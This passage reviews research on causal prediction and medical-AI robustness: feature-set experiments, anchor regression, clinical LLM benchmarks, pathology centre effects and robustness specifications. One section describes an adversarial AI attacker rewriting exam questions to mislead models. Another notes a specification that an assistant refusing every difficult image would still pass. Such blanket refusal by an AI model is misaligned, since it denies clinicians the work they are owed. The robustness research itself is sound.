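The table shows five of the tasks:

| Task | New setting | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
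| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | People of a different race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South of the US | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using tree-based methods, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to cope with distribution shift. In the eight tasks with enough data from at least two training settings, they also tried five causal methods, including invariant risk minimization. They picked the best version of each method by its accuracy in the original settings, as a developer without data from the new setting would have to do.

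Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, in both the original and the new settings, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new setting than the models with all the features. They lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, because they gave nearly everyone the more common answer.

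The size of the advantage varied a lot between tasks. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% to 80% across the three sets of features and a rule that gives everyone the same answer. For diabetes, the same comparison ranged only from roughly 82.5% to 83.5%. Even the best diabetes models were little help in identifying who has the disease. Their accuracy in the new setting was only about 56% when people with and without diabetes counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

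The causal methods did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Algorithms for finding causal parents rarely found any. The PC algorithm returned some in 4 of 14 tasks, and for diabetes it returned only high blood pressure, which is an effect of diabetes according to the research Nastl and Hardt consulted.

The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had them. Models that used only the anti-causal features were no better in the original settings than giving everyone the same answer, and in two tasks they failed badly in the new setting. The linear example shows how an effect of the target can still help, since the blood marker improves the prediction as long as its relationship to the disease does not change too much.

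Nastl and Hardt sorted thousands of features by hand, which was bound to produce some mistakes, so they checked whether misplaced features could explain their results. They removed single features from the causal sets, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and in 14 tasks also tried 500 random selections of features. Almost none of these sets did significantly better than the full set of features. The exception was a task about whether students in an online learning programme answer questions correctly, where accuracy at new schools improved when the models ignored which skill a question tested. But the skill tested is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so this exception doesn't support the case for causal predictors.

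The results are strong evidence against selecting only the features that are most certainly causal, at least for data like these. But this selection rule is very restrictive. The five causal features for predicting hospital deaths were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so those models did not use the patient's heart rate or blood pressure. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer. The arguably causal sets, by contrast, sometimes included almost every feature. For sepsis, the set contained 39 of the 40 features, so comparing it with all 40 is a very weak test of causation.

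The experiment also tested only one new setting per task, whereas the theorem is about the worst case across all possible settings. A causal predictor could do worse than another predictor in New England and still have the best worst-case performance, but that would matter little to a developer who wants a model for New England.

### Whether the features were really causal

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that Nastl and Hardt's experiment didn't meet the theory's conditions. They looked at three of the tasks where causal predictors had lost by the most: income, voting and public health insurance. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix to compare how much each feature's relationship to the target changed between settings.

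Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had changed the most, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulty with vision in the insurance task. Many of the other features had barely changed. If causal mechanisms stay the same, one would expect the reverse. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the target. A model with access to all the features could use the stable ones, so it is unsurprising that it did better.

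This evidence is weaker than it looks because the plots show one feature at a time, while the theory implies a stable relationship between the target and all its causal parents together. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on age and smoking in the same way everywhere. If older people smoke more in one region and less in another, the link between age and disease will differ between the regions, even though both features are causal. Some of the unstable features may therefore be real causes.

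Machlanski and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data to show when causal predictors do win. They generated the target from this formula:

y = ax + s × (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. The number s controls how the non-causal features relate to the target. It was 1 in the training data and either 1 or −1 in the test data. Linear regression on all the features was more accurate than regression on x alone when s stayed at 1, but less accurate when s changed to −1.

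With a single non-causal feature, b = 1, and independent features of variance 1, the squared error is 1 + s² for the causal predictor and 1 + (1 − s)² for the other one:

| Value of s in the test data | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The causal predictor does better once the non-causal relationship falls below half its original strength. A complete reversal is therefore a much larger change than necessary, and it would be unusual in real data. The formula is also an odd illustration of the theory because it calculates y from r. If we read it as a causal mechanism, r is a cause of y, and changing s changes the mechanism of y. The experiment shows that relying on an unstable feature is risky, but that would also be true if the feature were a cause.

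Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues say much the same about the assumptions. The two sides still disagree about whether the failure lies in how Nastl and Hardt chose the features or in the idea of causal prediction for such data. Machlanski and colleagues object that nobody checked whether the features were stable before calling them causal. Nastl and Hardt had already argued that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

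Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction, which tests features for stability, to six tasks. In four, including income, no set of features passed the test. In the voting task, the method found no causal features. For unemployment, it returned two features: the person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt regarded neither as a cause of unemployment, and the second is plainly an effect of it.

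So a stability check would have left a developer with almost no features to use. That supports Machlanski and colleagues' view that the assumptions failed, but also Nastl and Hardt's practical advice to use all the features. The check isn't conclusive, because with many records it can reject a set of features over a tiny difference between settings, and a set that is only approximately stable might still predict well.

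The claim that causal predictors hold up across settings also risks being circular. If a feature that turns out to be unstable is by definition not causal, no experiment could count against the claim. Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar circularity in how people interpret interventions. To make the claim testable, advocates would have to name the causal features, and the changes these should withstand, before seeing how the models perform.

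Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical cases where causal reasoning might help. One is an old dataset in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records could classify patients with asthma as safe to stay at home. The other is a hospital that changed its record system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records became much less accurate, while those that used measurements grouped by clinical meaning remained surprisingly accurate. This supports causal reasoning only indirectly, because the experts who grouped the measurements didn't group them by cause.

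### Hidden causes and the features that reveal them

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that non-causal features help because settings often differ in hidden variables that affect both the features and the target. For example, hospitals with sicker patients may use more of a drug. Within each hospital, patients who get more of it do better, but the drug appears harmful in the combined records.

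Reddy and colleagues created artificial data with this pattern, using one feature, one hidden variable and several environments. A regression on the feature alone learned a relationship in the wrong direction. Methods designed for distribution shift, including invariant risk minimization, behaved similarly. When they added summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's average, the regression recovered the right direction. The predictions improved further when they added a feature that was correlated with the hidden variable but did not cause the target.

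Such a feature is a proxy for the hidden variable, like the blood marker when a new strain made the disease more severe. It changes along with the unrecorded cause, so a model that uses it can adjust its predictions, while a model that uses only the recorded causes cannot. This could explain why the state where people live helped to predict high blood pressure in Nastl and Hardt's data, even though they did not class it as a cause. But a proxy helps only while its link to the hidden variable holds, and a new testing policy could break that link for test orders.

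*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy et al., ICLR 2026) reuses Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. The table shows accuracy in new settings for five training methods. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst training environment, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
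| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features performed worst with every method, as in the earlier experiment. But the arguably causal features performed slightly better than the full set with three of the five methods. Even with XGBoost, the most accurate method, using the full set instead added only 0.3 percentage points. Keeping plausible causes seems to matter much more than including every remaining feature. The two methods designed for stability across environments, invariant risk minimization and VREx, were the least accurate with all three feature sets.

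### Anchor regression in intensive care

Anchor regression, a compromise between causal and ordinary prediction, has done somewhat better on medical data. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied it to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China, using the database each patient came from as the anchor. They also developed a version that uses decision trees, for which the worst-case guarantee is unproven.

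Londschien and colleagues tested each model on a database that was not used to train it. One task was to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable γ, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% for four of the databases and about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, whose patients differed most from the training data. Because these gains sound small, they also calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For some databases, anchor regression roughly doubled that number.

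The results are less encouraging for the children's hospital, where training on fewer than 100 of its own patients was enough to match the models trained on the other databases, with or without the anchor penalty. A hospital that differs so much from the training data would probably gain more by collecting a small amount of its own data than by choosing a more robust method.

The theory assumes that the databases differ only by linear shifts, which would make the prediction task equally hard everywhere. But the differences in difficulty between databases were much larger than the improvement from the anchor penalty. The method also helped when the anchor was the patient's diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes break the rule that nothing else in the data may affect the anchor. Anchor regression can therefore be useful where its guarantee doesn't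 apply, but then we can learn how far to trust it only from experience.

The usual way to choose γ is to leave out one training database at a time and see which value works best on it. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which worked well for hospitals similar to those in the training data but were too low for the most unusual ones. Data from similar hospitals can't be used to estimate how different the next one will be, so a developer who wants stronger protection has to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for.

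## Testing medical AI without an agreed causal graph

Many developers of medical AI never get as far as deciding how large a shift to prepare for. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models, the large, adaptable models their article is about, and recorded what evidence of robustness came with each one:

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
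| Consistent results on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Results on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Results on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Results on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages fit a total of 51 models, in which case only five had results from an external site and three had results on shifted data. Consistent results across datasets are weak evidence of robustness because, as Xian and colleagues point out, nobody generally knows how the datasets are related. If two hospitals order tests in the same way, a model that works at both could still fail when one changes its policy.

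Missing causal graphs can't explain most of this gap. A developer doesn't need a graph to test a model on another hospital's data, yet about nine in ten of the models had no published results from such a test. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a hospital choosing a model could not have used them.

### The two studies behind the fifth premise

Premise 5 says that theoretical guarantees don't necessarily produce effective robustness in specialised fields. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), one of two studies that Xian and colleagues cite for this premise, tested Llama 2 and models built on it. It used the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly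 of historical interest.

On 80 of these patients, with all the information provided at the start, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors'. The models did even worse when they had to request examinations and tests themselves. For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on the full dataset fell from 58.8% to 45.5%.

Hager and colleagues also changed how they presented a case without changing the patient. Reordering the examination, laboratory results and scans changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered another model's accuracy on inflamed gallbladders by 10.6 points. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it received only the patient's history and laboratory results than when it received the full case information.

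*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) turned 2,000 written case descriptions into conversations, with an AI model playing the patient. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82.0% of cases when it read the description, but in only 62.7% when it had to question the patient. Without the options, its accuracy was 48.6% with the description and 26.4% with the conversation.

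Johri and colleagues then rewrote what the patient had revealed in each conversation as a single paragraph. This raised GPT-4's accuracy with the four options to 66.9%. So about 4 of the 19 points it had lost came from having the facts scattered over a conversation. Most of the other 15 probably came from facts the patient never revealed.

Both studies show that a good exam score is a poor guide to how a model handles a different task. They could not have shown a causal guarantee failing, because neither involved a theorem, causal graph or causal predictor. The comparisons on health records are better evidence for premise 5, since causal predictors usually did worse there than models that used all the features.

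Xian and colleagues cite the same two studies again to support making test cases by modifying real records, and here the citation fits well. Reordering a patient's record is an interventional test because it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Hager and colleagues could do this without drawing a causal graph because they made the change themselves and knew it couldn't affect the patient's disease. The difficulty described in premise 2 is much smaller for changes a tester can make directly to the input than for changes in how a hospital works.

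### Newer models in simulated consultations

Models have improved a great deal since those studies, but many are still weak at gathering information. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated consultations from 1,000 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model being tested starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. It can then ask questions and request tests, up to 50 in total. The simulated patient answers only what the model asks, and the test results come from the published case.

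Every model was less accurate in these consultations than when it read the complete case. Ravenda and colleagues attribute much of the loss to poor questions, and found that weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest ones when the right questions were asked. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy in conversation was roughly half that on a written record.

However, *KlinikeBench* (2026) found that the drop isn't universal. Across 333 tasks, GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate in conversation than with a written summary, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% with the summary to 29.4% in conversation. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the summary covered symptoms and medical history, while models in the interactive version could also use tools that may have given them additional information.

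A smaller DeepSeek model scored 64.2% with the summary, almost the same as DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only 18.0% in conversation. The summary scores alone would have given no reason to prefer either model. Newer models failed most tasks under the benchmark's strict standard of success. GPT-6 Astra passed 28% with the default step limit and 36% with no limit, while Claude Opus 5 passed 34% and 38%.

These benchmarks measure one large change, from reading a case to investigating it. They can't show how a model would perform with a different kind of patient or under a new testing policy. A larger set of real cases would make it easier to test these changes. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach of Hager and colleagues to build a new benchmark with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, up from 2,400 cases and four diseases.

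*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used an AI attacker to look for each model's weak points by rewriting exam questions. The attacker had up to five rounds per question and could adapt to the model's replies, but it had to choose from six predefined kinds of change, such as adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible detail. On average, 94% of the answers that had been correct became wrong, compared with 69% for o4-mini, the most resilient model.

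Those figures don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because patients don't search for wording that will mislead it. The tested models, which included o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are also no longer current. The design still supports premise 1, because even this adaptive attacker needed a predefined set of changes.

### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so images of similar tissue can look different. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined whether ten pathology models represented the tissue or the medical centre it came from. The study used 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five centres.

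A pathology model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar lists mean that the model treats the images as similar. For every image, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 most similar others and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all images. If an average of 30 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type matters more than the centre. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its features with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the type of cancer.

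A model can represent the centre without relying on it for diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also looked at classification mistakes. They used a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and identified the neighbours that led it to wrong answers. If the centre were irrelevant, about 20% of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, above 95% of the closest ones did.

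This is good evidence that the models treat features of the laboratory as signs of disease, but it doesn't show which difference between the centres is responsible. The centres may differ in their patients as well as their stains and scanners. A hospital that is about to replace its scanner needs to know the effect of the scanner alone.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports partial success in making ten pathology models less sensitive to scanners and stains through further training. Their average score on a newer benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87, though its index isn't directly comparable with the one above. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, but its predecessor, Phikon, reached only 0.63.

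The improvement carried over to images from five Dutch hospitals that weren't part of the extra training. Before that training, Phikon-v2's features grouped these images by hospital, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups matched the presence of cancer and had almost no relation to the hospital. The models also became slightly better on average at other tasks, such as predicting gene activity from an image, so they don't seem to have lost useful information by becoming more stable.

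Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index describes a model's features and doesn't directly measure whether the model's predictions stay accurate in a new laboratory. The interventional robustness score for learned features has the same limitation.

### Forty ways to damage a medical image

Another approach is to alter the images deliberately. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 40 kinds of alteration. Twelve, such as blur and compression, can affect any image. The other 28 imitate problems specific to particular medical equipment, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans or the shadows in ultrasound images. Each alteration has up to five levels of severity, set by how similar the altered image remains to the original.

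Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions about clean images correctly, the most of five models, but lost 36.1 points when the images were altered. GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost only about 6 points, so it did better than Gemini on the altered images. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points. But when it had to mark where something was in an image, a task that needed extra training, altering the images reduced its score from 65.4% to 22.3%. These models are no longer current, but the results show that the same model's robustness can depend heavily on the task.

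Cui and colleagues conclude that tests need to include alterations specific to medicine, because these made up nine of the 15 most damaging alterations for models that outline organs and tumours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they applied only 19 kinds of alteration there, so the top 15 included most of them. In the versions with full retraining, the medical alterations did more damage than the general ones on three of the five datasets and less on the other two.

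The severity levels also don't reflect how often alterations occur in hospitals. The benchmark gives its alterations medical names but sets their severity by how much they change the image, so two can have the same severity even if one happens every day and the other almost never. A hospital would still have to find out which of the 200 combinations of type and severity its own scanners produce.

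In all these tests, the right answer stays the same when the image changes. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) also ran a test in which the right answer changes. For 40 multiple-choice questions about medical images, they replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues admit that the new images may have been harder to read, but part of the drop could be because the model had learned to associate certain questions with certain answers.

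Xian and colleagues define interventional robustness as behaviour that doesn't vary under an intervention. By that definition, a model that ignored the new images would be perfectly robust. A test of medical AI therefore has to specify how each change affects the correct answer, which requires a little causal knowledge even without a causal graph.

### Robustness specifications

Xian and colleagues propose a robustness specification rather than a general framework. The specification is a written list of the situations in which a particular system must keep working, with tests for each. They took the idea from software engineering, where developers with limited time run the most important tests first. A specification has to link each way the data might get worse to the aspect of performance that needs protecting.

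They wrote two examples, one for a chatbot that helps customers buy non-prescription medicines and one for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. Both are illustrations, and Xian and colleagues have not tested a real system against them. The chatbot's list has nine entries and the assistant's has ten. Some of them need much more causal knowledge than others:

| Entry | A possible test | What the tester has to know |
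|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: typos and rewording | Misspell words in real requests | That the right answer stays the same |
| Chatbot: missing patient information | Delete the customer's other medicines | When the chatbot should ask or refuse |
| Chatbot: drug interactions | Add a medicine that makes the requested one dangerous | How the two drugs interact |
| MRI assistant: common image artefacts | Add blur from a patient's movement | How movement affects a real scan |
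| MRI assistant: scanners from the four largest vendors | Compare reports across vendors | Which patients each scanner is used for |

The first two entries show why a list is attractive. A pharmacist can write them without knowing anything about causal graphs, and a tester can turn them into hundreds of cases in an afternoon. They are also closer to what customers do than the random letter changes an adversarial test might use. The last entry is harder to test, because a tester can't turn one vendor's scan into another's by editing a few words.

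### From a list entry to a test

The MRI assistant's list mentions only data from the four largest vendors, which isn't yet a test. A hospital that has a scanner from vendor A and is thinking of buying one from vendor B could make it into one as follows:

1. Describe the change as an action. The hospital replaces scanner A with scanner B and uses B's standard settings, while the patients and the reasons for scanning them stay the same.
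2. Choose what to protect, such as the share of patients whose report misses an important finding.
3. Set a limit before seeing any results. For example, this share may rise by at most two percentage points.
4. Collect scans from scanner B, together with a reliable record of what was wrong with each patient.
5. Estimate how often the assistant would miss a finding if the hospital's own patients used scanner B. It passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase is below the limit.
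6. Do the same for the other vendors and report the worst result.

The fifth step is where a causal graph helps. Suppose the hospital treats many complicated cases, and the only available scans from vendor B come from a clinic that sees mostly simple ones. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Scanner A, at the hospital | Scanner B, at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated cases | 60% | 10% |
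| Findings missed in simple cases | 4% | 8% |
| Findings missed in complicated cases | 20% | 30% |
| Findings missed overall | 13.6% | 10.2% |

The assistant does worse with scanner B on both kinds of patient, but a tester who compared only the bottom row would conclude that it works better with scanner B. If the hospital bought scanner B and kept its patients, the assistant would miss findings in 21.2% of them (0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 30%) and fail the test by a wide margin.

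The graph that prevents this mistake is small:

- type of case → scanner
- type of case → missed finding
- scanner → image quality
- image quality → missed finding

The type of case is a confounder, so the tester has to compare patients with the same type of case. The graph also shows that the tester should not control for image quality, because the scanner affects the reports partly through it. Comparing only equally sharp images would remove part of the effect that the hospital wants to measure.

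A second trap arises when each patient's recorded diagnosis comes from radiologists who looked at the same scans. The causal graph then has another arrow, from image quality to the recorded diagnosis. A sharper scanner would let the radiologists find more small tumours, so the assistant might appear to miss more of them even if it had become no worse.

Adjusting for the type of case works only if both scanners have examined both types. The Dutch images in the study by Filiot and colleagues do not meet a similar condition. Three hospitals used the same model of scanner, but the other two each used a model that no other hospital in the data used, so no adjustment could separate the effects of those two scanners from the effects of everything else about their hospitals, such as how they stain tissue.

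Examining the same patients on both scanners removes the problem of differences between the two groups, and it requires fewer patients. With 1,000 different patients on each scanner and about 10% of findings missed, the margin of error for the difference is 2.6 percentage points, which is too wide to check a limit of two points. If the same 1,000 patients used both scanners and the outcome differed between scanners for 4% of them, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

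Changing only the scanner is easy in pathology, where a laboratory can put one glass slide through several machines. Filiot and colleagues describe a dataset of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and another that combines seven scanners with 13 staining conditions. The same test in MRI would require scanning each patient again on a second machine, which hospitals could probably do more easily for dozens of volunteers than for a thousand.

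The number from the sixth step is the worst result over a set of changes that the tester chose in advance, so the list entry is now an interventional robustness test, with one intervention for each new vendor.

### What a list leaves out

The specification therefore also depends on changes chosen in advance, and Xian and colleagues call it predefined. Many of its entries are interventions, though they are described in medical rather than statistical terms.

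A list also provides no evidence about anything that isn't on it, and a long list can create the same false confidence as a narrow intervention set. Neither example includes a change in the patient population. The MRI assistant could pass all ten entries and still fail when a hospital begins to scan older patients or to screen healthy people, among whom disease is much rarer. This is surprising, since Xian and colleagues name changes in patients' ages and in disease prevalence among the shifts that matter in medicine.

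Several entries are also too vague for an assistant to fail them. The MRI list requires the assistant to have been extensively tested on common artefacts but doesn't state how severe they may be or how many errors are acceptable. It also sensibly allows the assistant to refuse when an image is too poor, but an assistant that refused every difficult image would pass unless the specification limited refusals.

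Changes can also occur together. A hospital may get a new scanner in the same month as a new group of patients, and a model that works well after either change might not work well after both. Ten entries form 45 pairs, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. In the car-insurance example, adding up the effects of separate changes underestimated the worst case.

Xian and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They argue that technical tests often cover far more situations than are meaningful in practice, and that for efficiency, it is enough to test the problems people commonly expect. They don't claim that a specification protects against every possible change. The earlier worst case in which doctors test only healthy patients supports their argument. They also want a wide community to endorse each list, which would make it harder for a developer to leave out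 an inconvenient entry. To find weaknesses that the tests missed, they suggest using reports of failures.

This is a good argument for using lists when testing is limited. A hospital that can run only 20 tests is better off starting with the four largest scanner vendors than with a theorem about unlimited environments. But testing for expected problems is enough only if people expect the right ones, and failure reports arrive only after the model has failed on a patient.

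A rough causal graph could help the people who write the list find its gaps earlier, even if experts disagree about the graph's details. They could sketch what determines the assistant's input, including who gets ill, whom doctors send for a scan, which scanner the hospital uses and how its staff set it up. They could then check whether the list has an entry for each. In the MRI example, it has entries for the scanner and its settings, but not for who gets ill or whom doctors send for a scan.
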